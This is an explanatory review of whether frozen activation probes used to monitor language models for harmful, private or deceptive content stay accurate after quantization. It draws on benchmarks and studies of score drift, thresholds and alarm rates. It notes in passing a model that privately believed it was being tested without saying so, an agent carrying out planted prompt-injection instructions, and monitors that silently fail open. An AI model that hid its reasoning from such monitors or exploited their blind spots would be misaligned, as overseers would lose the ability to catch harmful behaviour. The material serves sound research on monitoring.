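# Do safety probes and activation monitors stay valid after a model is quantized?

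## What activation monitors read and what quantization changes

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt and producing an answer. It raises an alarm when a safety-relevant property seems present, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, personal data in a prompt, or deception in the reply. Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, as low-bit numbers to save memory and computation. Developers usually train and calibrate a monitor on the full-precision model, which has 16-bit weights, but often serve users a copy with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The activations in that copy differ somewhat from those the monitor was trained on.

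### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model whose weights anyone can download, the list has 3,584 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in this model. Each layer performs a calculation on the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. If h₀ is a token's starting vector and f₁ is the calculation in layer 1, the stream after that layer is

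h₁ = h₀ + f₁(h₀)

and every later layer adds its own term in the same way. The calculation f also mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt.

Most quantization methods round a model's weights, which are the numbers inside each f that stay the same for every prompt. Monitors read activations such as h, which are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt.

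A monitor can read the stream at any depth. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reads it at the last token of the prompt, after layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) read the vectors at every token from a layer halfway through the model.

### How a linear probe turns activations into a score

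The simplest monitor is a linear probe. To build one, a developer collects prompts with labels, harmful or benign, runs them through the model and saves the activations. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, then looks for one probe weight per activation value, plus a constant, such that harmful prompts get high totals and benign prompts get low ones. The score of a new prompt is

score = w · h + b

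where h is the activation vector, w is the list of probe weights and b is the constant. The dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. Take three activation values instead of thousands, with h = (0.9, −0.4, 1.2), w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −1.0. The score is 1.35 + 0.40 + 0.60 − 1.0 = 1.35. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. (Adding a suitable direction to the activations, instead of measuring along one, can steer what the model does.)

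During training, logistic regression converts each score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes. The conversion keeps prompts in the same order, so a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the raw score.

Probes need little data and almost no computation. Duan uses at most 1,000 labelled prompts for each monitor and keeps 30% for testing. Kramár and colleagues train on 3,175. The model has already computed the activations while answering, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. The best of the Gemini probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model needs for the same classification.

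A frozen probe keeps the same w and b while the model underneath changes. Duan states that this requires the altered model to keep the original's architecture and tokenizer, so that its layers still correspond to the original's and each entry of w still has a matching entry in h. Quantization meets that condition, so a frozen probe will always run on a quantized model and return a score, with no error message if the score has become misleading.

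### Thresholds, operating points and AUROC

A monitor raises an alarm when an example scores at or above a threshold, which developers often set using only benign examples. For instance, a developer might run 1,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Barring ties, ten of those prompts trigger an alarm, so the false-positive rate, the share of benign examples that trigger an alarm, is 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful examples that score at or above the same threshold. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point.

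Choosing an operating point means deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on a validation set. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has weight 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. They weight ordinary traffic so heavily because real attacks are rare. With those weights, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught about 91% of short attacks. With an earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, a probe of the same design flagged 0.21% and caught about 83%. On a million ordinary short prompts a day, the first probe would raise 7,000 false alarms and the second 2,100.

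Researchers often prefer AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three benign prompts score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-benign pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it is a good summary of whether the information is still there for the probe to read, but it does not measure how many alarms a deployed monitor will raise.

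### What rounding does to weights

Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 8 bits they take up 7 gigabytes, and at 4 bits 3.5, plus a small overhead. Using fewer bits can also speed up text generation, because much of the time is spent moving weights from memory to the processor.

The basic operation is rounding to a grid. Four bits can encode 16 values, and a simple symmetric grid uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, together with a shared step size. To quantize five weights whose largest entry is 0.84, divide 0.84 by 7 to get a step of 0.12, then replace each weight by the nearest multiple of the step:

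| Original weight | Stored integer | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 | 0.84 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 0.47 | 4 | 0.48 | +0.01 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The error on this grid is at most half a step, or 0.06. An 8-bit grid uses the whole numbers from −127 to 127, so the same five weights would have a step of about 0.0066 and a maximum error of about 0.0033, roughly 18 times smaller.

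The harm from rounding errors depends on the inputs the weights multiply. With inputs of (1, 2, −1, 0.5, 3), the original weights give a total of 0.205 and the rounded ones give 0.240, because the errors largely cancel. With the signs of the second and third inputs flipped, the totals are 1.645 and 1.920. The errors now all add in the same direction, so the gap is about eight times as large. The damage from quantization therefore varies from prompt to prompt even though the rounded weights are fixed.

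Extreme values are the main practical problem. If the largest of the five weights were 8.4, the step would grow to 1.2 and the other four would round to zero. Real methods therefore give each small block of weights, often 64 or 128, its own step size.

### Weight-only and weight-and-activation methods

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in few bits but keeps the activations at 16 bits, and the software converts the weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the activations that enter each multiplication, so the processor can do the arithmetic on small integers. It is called W8A8 when weights and activations both have 8 bits. Activations are harder to round than weights because a few positions in the vector tend to hold values far larger than the rest. Covering those large values requires wider spacing between the rounding levels,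 so the other values are rounded less precisely.

Duan tests five methods that are in wide use:

- LLM.int8() does most of each multiplication with 8-bit weights and activations, and handles the few positions with extreme activation values in 16 bits.
- NF4 stores each weight as one of 16 levels, crowded near zero and sparse further out, to match the bell curve that trained weights roughly follow.
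- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights column by column, and after each column adjusts the columns still to come so that they offset the error on a set of sample inputs.
- AWQ uses sample inputs to find the weights that meet the largest activations, and scales those weights up before rounding so that they lose less precision.
- SmoothQuant shrinks the extreme activation values by a constant and enlarges the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged and makes both sides easier to round to 8 bits.

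NF4, GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights, usually to 4 bits. LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant also round activations. Duan reports LLM.int8() and NF4 as one family because both come from the bitsandbytes library, so an average over that family combines a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits with one that rounds only weights, to 4 bits.

GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant are all calibrated on sample text, usually ordinary prose or code. They are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original on that text. They don't specifically protect activations on harmful prompts, or the direction w that a particular probe reads.

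### Where the mismatch arises

Under either kind of quantization, the residual stream usually stays at 16 bits, so a probe on a quantized model reads 16-bit numbers that the model computed using rounded values. We can write the quantized model's activation vector as h + d, where h is the vector the full-precision model would have produced on the same prompt and d is the drift.

Drift builds up layer by layer. Write f′ for a layer's calculation with rounded weights. By the time the stream leaves that layer, d has three parts:

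- the drift that was already in the stream when it arrived;
- the fresh error f′(h + d) − f(h + d), which comes from this layer's own rounding;
- the knock-on error f(h + d) − f(h), which comes from feeding a slightly wrong vector into the layer, and which would appear even if this layer had kept its original weights.

Later parts can cancel earlier ones or add to them, so a bound on each weight's error gives no simple bound on d, and researchers have to measure d.

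For a linear probe, the consequence is exact:

w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

A drift d changes the probe's score by exactly w · d. In the example above, d = (0.05, 0.10, −0.04) changes the score by 0.075 − 0.100 − 0.020 = −0.045, from 1.35 to about 1.31. A drift of the same length along w would change it by 0.22, while one at right angles to w would leave it unchanged. The total drift therefore matters less to a probe than the part that lies along w.

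A random drift would typically move the score by about a sixtieth of the worst case, because in a space with 3,584 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given w. But rounding error may not behave like random noise, because the same rounded weights act on every prompt and part of d may recur from one prompt to the next. The score change w · d can be split into its average over many prompts and its variation around that average. If the average shift is the same for harmful and benign prompts, it leaves their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged, though it can change how many scores cross a fixed threshold. Variation around the average can reorder prompts, and so can an average shift that differs between the two groups.

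A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the probe on activations from the quantized model. This requires training a separate probe for every format in which the model is served, and whoever quantizes the model needs the labelled prompts. If one group trains the monitor and another quantizes the model, they will probably use a frozen probe.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, also produces drifted activations of the form h + d, so the same formula for the score applies. But quantization methods try to preserve the function from inputs to outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it, and Duan offers this as the likely reason the two might affect probes differently. A result about fine-tuning can show what drift does to a frozen probe, but not how much drift quantization causes.

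### Who uses activation monitors now

Google runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which used cyberattack prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the probe they selected, a small neural network transforms the vector at each token, and ten sets of learned weights determine how much each token counts. The probe then averages the results within sliding windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. They needed this more elaborate design because a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks they placed inside very long prompts, where thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones.

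For a probe of this kind, w · d is only a guide to how the score will change. Small drift still causes small changes in the score, but their size depends on the prompt. Taking a maximum could also bias the score slightly upward, because an error that raises any one window can raise the final score, while an error that lowers a window matters only if that window was the highest. The Gemini experiments do not test this, because Kramár and colleagues study changes in the prompts, such as longer inputs, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), but no changes in the model.

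They also study a two-stage system in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. The system uses two score thresholds, so drift in the scores could change how much compute it uses as well as its accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues report the layer, the training settings and the type of hardware, but not the precision at which Google serves Gemini. If the training activations came from a model running in the same number format that users get, quantization creates no mismatch for the probes.

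Anthropic is interested for a different reason. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that monitors which read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as more of the thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

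*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one tool that makes such translations, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a residual-stream vector in words, a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Anthropic used the tool in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The autoencoder has no single direction w, but it too is trained on one model's activations, and it would receive h + d from a quantized copy.

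Lindsey argues for reading activations because written reasoning leaves things out, and this argument doesn't involve the precision at which Anthropic serves Claude. Direct evidence on quantization comes from open-weight models, where researchers can run the full-precision and quantized versions on the same prompts.

### Three views of what happens to a frozen monitor

Some expect monitors to stay valid because quantization methods keep a model's computations close enough to the original that little of the resulting change in activations falls along the directions probes read. Others, more cautiously, expect harmful prompts to keep scoring higher than benign ones but the scores to shift relative to a fixed threshold, which may change how often the monitor raises an alarm. Still others worry more about the model itself, because rounding may change its tendency to refuse harmful requests even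 while the probe keeps working.

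## The case that quantization leaves monitors intact

People who expect monitors to survive quantization argue that rounding errors push a probe's score up about as often as down, so most of them cancel. In a benchmark, Duan applied frozen probes to quantized copies of two chat models and found that the probes' AUROC hardly changed.

### Why rounding errors tend to cancel

Quantization methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs, which indirectly helps preserve the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream by taking thousands of dot products with it, and a linear probe takes one more. If quantization shifted the stream enough to make most of these products inaccurate, later layers would compute from wrong values and the model's answers would get noticeably worse. A quantized model that still answers well has therefore probably kept most directions in the stream readable. The probe's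 direction w may not be one of them, because the model may make little use of it.

There is also a statistical reason to expect small changes. The score change w · d is a sum with one term for each activation value:

w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Suppose the errors d₁ to dₙ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Its standard deviation is σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

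Suppose a probe reads the 3,584 activation values of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and each of its weights is +1 or −1, so that ‖w‖ is √3,584, or about 60. Also suppose that harmful prompts differ from benign ones by 0.1 in every activation value, always in the direction that raises the score, and that σ is 0.1 too, which makes the rounding error in any single value as large as the signal. Over all the values, the signal adds up to 3,584 × 0.1, or about 358, but the error comes to only about 60 × 0.1, or 6, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions while independent error grows with its square root.

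With real probes, the scores of harmful and benign prompts usually overlap a little even before quantization. The effect of rounding noise depends on how large it is relative to the existing spread of scores within each class. If that spread is s, independent noise raises it to √(s² + σ²‖w‖²), so noise a fifth as large as s widens the spread by only 2%. For two bell curves whose means lie two standard deviations apart, this would lower the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.917.

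Errors don't cancel when they line up with w. If each error in the example above also included a constant 0.01 with the same sign as its probe weight, this aligned part would be a tenth the size of the random part but would add up to about 36, six times the random total. If the whole error of 0.1 had the same sign as the weight in every activation value, the score would change by 358, as much as the entire difference between harmful and benign prompts. Such a shift could harm the ranking only if it differed between prompts.

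### How independent real rounding errors are

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested when quantization error behaves like random noise. They rounded the residual stream after a single layer and compared the damage with that from random noise of the same size and from the real error with the sign of each entry flipped at random. At 3 bits, models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at copying a repeated sequence with the real error, 68% with random noise and 70% with random signs. Errors of the same size were far more harmful when they kept their original pattern of signs.

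The cause was the rounding of small values to zero. A few extreme activations make the quantization steps large, and every value smaller than half a step becomes zero. These errors all move values towards zero, so they remove part of the signal instead of adding noise to it. In the most extreme layer inputs that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured, 93–98% of the values became zero at 4 bits. Many 4-bit methods therefore rotate the activations first, which spreads the extreme values over all positions. After a full rotation, only 19–22% of the values became zero, and the pattern of signs mattered much less. For example, of the 777 general-knowledge questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly at full precision, it answered 227 incorrectly after quantization, compared with 242 when the signs were random.

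These experiments rounded activations to 3 or 4 bits. The methods in Duan's benchmark keep activations at 8 or 16 bits, so rounding removes much less. The findings show that the cancellation argument can fail when activations are rounded this coarsely, but they are not evidence that it fails for weight-only quantization.

How rounding errors are arranged among the weights also matters, at least for a model's answers. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences that gave it a hidden preference for pandas. They quantized it to 4 bits with HQQ, a weight-only method that needs no sample text, then shuffled the rounding errors among the weights in each group of 64, leaving the size of every error unchanged. Depending on the shuffle, the preference in the model's answers ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its strength at 16 bits.

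The model's activations were much steadier. Training had added a direction to the residual stream at layer 14, and under 4-bit HQQ that direction kept up to 98% of its original strength. A probe for the preference would use a similar direction, so the result is evidence that the probe would survive quantization. But Masud and Shefa measured the direction as the difference between the model before and after training, with both versions quantized in the same way. The subtraction removed any drift common to both versions, but that drift could still affect a frozen probe.

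### Duan's benchmark

Duan measured the whole effect on frozen probes. The experiment began with 16-bit copies of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and with four monitoring tasks:

- The harmfulness monitor flags prompts that human or automated labellers have marked as harmful.
- The privacy monitor flags text that contains personal information.
- The refusal monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.
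- The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations on the same topics, using prompts built from templates.

Duan trained five linear probes for every model and task at each of six layers. Each probe was trained on a random 85% of the training prompts, selected with a different seed. Duan then froze the probes, altered the model, ran the same held-out prompts through it and used the probes to score the new activations. Each combination of model, task, layer, seed and alteration counts as one cell.

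Duan fixed three criteria before the full run. A cell was eligible only if its probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model, and every completed cell met this criterion. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop. A probe whose AUROC fell below 0.70 counted as an operational failure, regardless of its original AUROC.

| Change to the model | Models | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
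|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() and NF4 | Both | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.46% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Qwen only | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.33% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style W8A8 | Qwen only | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Both | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged | Both | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | Both | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

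The top three rows cover quantization alone. Of their 840 cells, 16 (1.90%) had a big drop, and none fell below 0.70. The worst of the three medians, −0.0062, means that only about six more harmful-benign pairs per thousand are ranked in the wrong order.

The result does not depend much on Duan's choices. With the cut-off for a big drop set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Leaving out the high-stakes task, whose template prompts are easier to classify than real ones would be, raises the quantization rate only to 2.54% (16 of the remaining 630 cells). All the big drops under quantization came from the other three tasks.

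Under quantization, the typical change in AUROC also stayed close to zero at every layer Duan tested. Probes late in the model might have been expected to degrade most, because drift builds up from layer to layer.

### The contrast with fine-tuning

The lower half of the table measures a different change, fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small extra matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Duan trained three of these adapters: one for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal information from text. Probe results were almost the same whether an adapter was merged into the weights or run alongside the model, so the harm to the probes comes from what the model learned.

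The fine-tuning results show that the benchmark can detect a stale probe, since the same probes often failed on the same test prompts once the model had changed enough. If quantization moved activations in a comparably harmful way, the benchmark would very probably have detected it.

They also show what a stale probe usually means. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of the fine-tuned models' activations, the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still there, but the frozen probes were reading along the wrong direction. (Duan could also repair the frozen probes without new labels.)

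QLoRA combines quantization with fine-tuning by training an adapter on a model already in NF4. It produced big drops in 53.75% of cells. LLM.int8() and NF4 together produced only seven big drops, so the rate for NF4 alone is at most 2.9%. Duan concludes that NF4 does little harm until someone fine-tunes on top of it. The cells with big drops under QLoRA are largely the ones that had big drops under ordinary LoRA, which supports this conclusion.

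It is less clear that a quantized base makes fine-tuning more damaging. The LoRA rate of 43.33% is an average over three adapters, but QLoRA used only the safety one. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore come from the training data rather than NF4. A fair comparison would compare QLoRA with only the safety adapter on the 16-bit model.

For a deployed monitor, it matters in practice whether developers only quantized the model or also fine-tuned it. They often do both before release. A probe trained before the fine-tuning is subject to the risks in the lower half of the table, whatever the final bit width.

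### How far the benchmark reaches

Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.18% to 3.07% for the rate of big drops under quantization. The interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the 840 cells as independent trials, when they are 168 settings with five seeds each. The five probes in a setting read the same activations on the same test prompts, and any two of them share about 85% of their training prompts, so if one has a big drop, the others probably do too.

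If the five seeds always agreed, there would be only 168 independent trials, and the same formula would give an interval of about 0.7% to 5.3%. The 16 big drops could come from as few as five settings. Even 168 is too high a count, since the settings share two models and four sets of prompts. The same correction widens the interval for LoRA to between 35.5% and 51.5%, so the contrast with fine-tuning remains clear, but the exact rate for quantization is not very reliable.

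Duan also ran GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 only on Qwen, because there were no suitable public copies of Gemma in those formats. That leaves 48 settings for GPTQ and AWQ together and 24 for W8A8. The 3.33% rate of big drops for GPTQ and AWQ is not directly comparable with the 1.46% rate for LLM.int8() and NF4, which includes Gemma. There were also only eight big drops in the first group and seven in the second, so the ranking of the methods could easily be chance.

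Two gaps are more serious for safety. Duan tested nothing below 4 bits, so the benchmark doesn't show where probes begin to fail. It also has no deception monitor. All four tasks concern what is in the prompt, and the probes read the activations at its last token. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on how it relates to information the model already has. That may be a weaker signal than the presence of a phone number or a request for a weapon, and a weaker signal is easier for rounding noise to obscure.

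### Evidence from other models and monitors

A second test of frozen probes reached the same conclusion on a different model. In 2026 an independent researcher used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to study whether quantization changes indicators that might bear on a model's welfare. The researcher published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, and quantized the model by rounding its weights to the nearest grid value, without the corrections that GPTQ or AWQ would add.

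The experiment used two welfare probes and a control. The exit probe predicted from earlier turns whether the model would use a tool to end the conversation. The distress probe distinguished conversations whose replies a judge model had scored high for frustration from those it had scored low. The control probe identified the kind of task, which is unrelated to welfare. The researcher trained all three on 16-bit activations and froze them before looking at any quantized model.

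The full-precision model had written the test conversations, and the researcher replayed the same text through every version. Each version yielded 12,591 activation vectors. Because the words were identical, any difference in the probes' scores came from rounding and not from a different reply. The AUROC barely moved:

| Frozen probe | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
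| Distress | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 |
| Task (control) | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The main measure was accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so the test could also have detected a general shift in the scores. The exit probe's accuracy changed by −0.001 at 8 bits and +0.004 at 4 bits. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.012, so a loss of much more than one percentage point is unlikely.

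To separate damage to welfare information from general damage, the researcher subtracted the control probe's change from the distress probe's. The differences were +0.001 at 8 bits and +0.010 at 4 bits. The null result is weaker for this probe because the smallest detectable change was 0.050, so the test could have missed a true loss of three or four points. The test also used a predicted probability of one half as its cut-off, far from the strict thresholds that safety monitors tend to need.

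Other studies cover larger models or other concepts, but they answer the question for a monitor that nobody retrains only if their probes were frozen, meaning fitted once at full precision and then left unchanged. Refitting a probe at each precision shows whether the information is still readable, but not whether the original probe can still read it. *ApexQuant* (2026) illustrates the difference with image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors.

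*NeuroFilter* (2026) describes linear probes that detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model over four times as large as Duan's biggest, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy at all but the earliest layers and reached 100% in the middle ones, in NF4, 8-bit and 16-bit precision. However, the paper does not specify whether it used the same probes at all three precisions. If each precision had its own probes, the result shows only that the information remains readable. The paper did use frozen probes to test fine-tuning. Consistent with Duan's fine-tuning result, probes from Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers when applied to the instruction-tuned version.

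Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how far apart two classes of prompt lie inside a model. The method takes 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. It finds the direction from the average benign activation to the average harmful one, places all the prompts along that direction and computes

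separation = (harmful mean − benign mean) / pooled standard deviation

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separation for harmful content fell 4.4%, from 5.67 at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits. This was the largest change among the three concepts Messenger tested; the other two were prompt injection and requests that a model should refuse. If the scores followed bell curves, both values would correspond to an AUROC above 0.9999, so the drop would hardly affect the ranking.

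With only 16 pairs, the separation is uncertain. Messenger resampled the pairs and got a 95% interval of 4.03 to 10.30 for the 16-bit model. The interval for the change after quantization would probably be narrower, because the same pairs went through both versions, but Messenger did not resample the quantized runs.

A more basic limitation is that Messenger recomputes the direction from each model's own activations, so the separation can stay high even when the direction turns. This happened in a copy of Gemma-2-9b-it that had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. Its separation for harmful content was 4.54, close to the original's 4.66, but its direction had turned by about 33 degrees on average across layers. Although this model was deliberately edited rather than quantized, it shows that a stable separation doesn't prove that a frozen probe still points in the right direction.

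Smaller changes in number format also appear harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those applied to prompts carry over between 32-bit and 16-bit formats, although the text a model generates can vary with the format. Rounding to 4 bits alters the model much more, so this result adds little to the direct tests by Duan and the welfare researcher.

### Too few benign prompts to test a strict threshold

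The direct tests support the claim that the ranking survives at 8 and 4 bits. They are much less informative about the strict thresholds at which running a monitor is practical for an operator. Duan reports recall (the true-positive rate) at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. But each task has at most 1,000 prompts, half of them benign, so the held-out 30% contains at most about 150 benign prompts, and fewer for the refusal task.

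A false-positive rate of 1% on 150 benign prompts amounts to 1.5 false alarms, so the threshold depends on the one or two prompts with the highest scores, and a small change in either score can move it substantially. The sample is also too small to estimate the true rate precisely. A monitor that raises one false alarm on 150 benign prompts could have a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%, a range that easily includes both Gemini operating points described earlier (0.21% and 0.7%).

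Duan also reports these recall figures by task, not by quantization method. The harmfulness monitor's median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points across 630 cells, 210 from quantized models and 420 from fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning could account for almost all of that fall, or quantization could have contributed several points.

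## The case that accurate ranking can hide a wrong alarm rate

A frozen monitor keeps the probe's weights and threshold from the full-precision model, but AUROC tests only the weights. If quantization raised every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC would stay the same, but more benign prompts would reach the threshold and trigger an alarm. Critics can therefore accept that the ranking survives at 8 and 4 bits and still doubt that the alarm rate does. Their best evidence comes from new model versions and further training, not from quantization.

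### How a small shift changes the alarm rate

Suppose that benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate then lies at 2.326. Suppose also that harmful scores follow a curve of the same shape with mean 3, so that the probe catches 75% of harmful prompts and has an AUROC of 0.983. The table shows three changes that apply to every score, harmful or benign:

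| Change to all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 0.3 | 2.1% | 83% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 0.3 | 0.4% | 65% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |

If the benign scores have a new mean m and a new standard deviation s, the false-positive rate becomes

1 − Φ((2.326 − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The rate is sensitive to m because the curve is steep in its tail. A rise of 0.27 in the mean doubles the false-positive rate, and a fall of 0.25 halves it. The stricter the threshold, the stronger the effect: adding 0.3 multiplies a 5% rate by 1.8, a 1% rate by 2.1 and a 0.1% rate by 2.6.

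Independent rounding noise also has little effect on the false-positive rate: noise a fifth as large as the existing spread of scores raises a 1% rate to only 1.1%. Drift that recurs from prompt to prompt is more dangerous. If w · d averages 0.3 standard deviations over benign prompts, their mean score shifts by that amount, and even a perfect AUROC doesn't limit how large this shift can be. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) makes the same point with constructed scores.

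A monitor can rank cases well and still have the wrong alarm rate, even when the model hasn't been changed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B as it read tool results containing planted instructions, to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out that goal. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant for 10%. The detection figure is rough because Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases, slightly more than the test contained.

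### What each direction of error costs

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a monitor as failing closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open when the rate falls by at least half.

A monitor that fails closed raises too many false alarms. If its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.1%, a million benign prompts a day produce about 21,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. About twice as many legitimate users get a refusal if each alarm blocks a request. If alarms go to reviewers instead, the operator needs about twice the staff or has to leave about half the alarms unread. The monitor also catches more harmful prompts, but the operator could already have had that benefit by lowering the threshold, and had decided it wasn't worth the extra false alarms.

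This problem is worse for agents, because the monitor may check a single task many times. Gao gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the false-positive rate of each check. With ten checks per task, a 1% false-positive rate per check interrupts about 10% of harmless tasks, and a 2.1% rate interrupts about 19%.

A monitor that fails open lets harmful prompts through. In the example above, subtracting 0.3 from every score raises the share of harmful prompts the monitor misses from 25% to 35%. This failure is also harder to notice, because operators see fewer alarms and fewer complaints. Unless they have labelled harmful prompts to test with, they can't tell whether the monitor has become less sensitive or more accurate.

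### Alarm rates after model updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens when a developer replaces a model with a newer one. Using the old model's activations, averaged over tokens, they trained linear probes to separate harmful from benign prompts and chose the layer by AUROC. They then set the threshold so that at most 1% of another 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts triggered an alarm. They ran separate test prompts through both models and applied the same probe and threshold to each.

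The experiment covered 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters, and none of the updates was a quantization. Two were tested on a second dataset, which makes 18 cells. Six updates turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. Five were version changes, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The other five were single steps of post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into a finished assistant.

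The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and fell to less than half in one. No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so the criteria that Duan used would not have flagged a single one. The table gives six of the cells:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | ×17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
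| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (both base) | ×3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | ×1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | ×0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference-tuning step | ×1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, final training step | ×0.91 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is larger than the ratio of those two figures because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. In the fourth row, the monitor lost half its detections while its AUROC fell by only 0.004. This is the only cell that failed open. The update also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back it can attend, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

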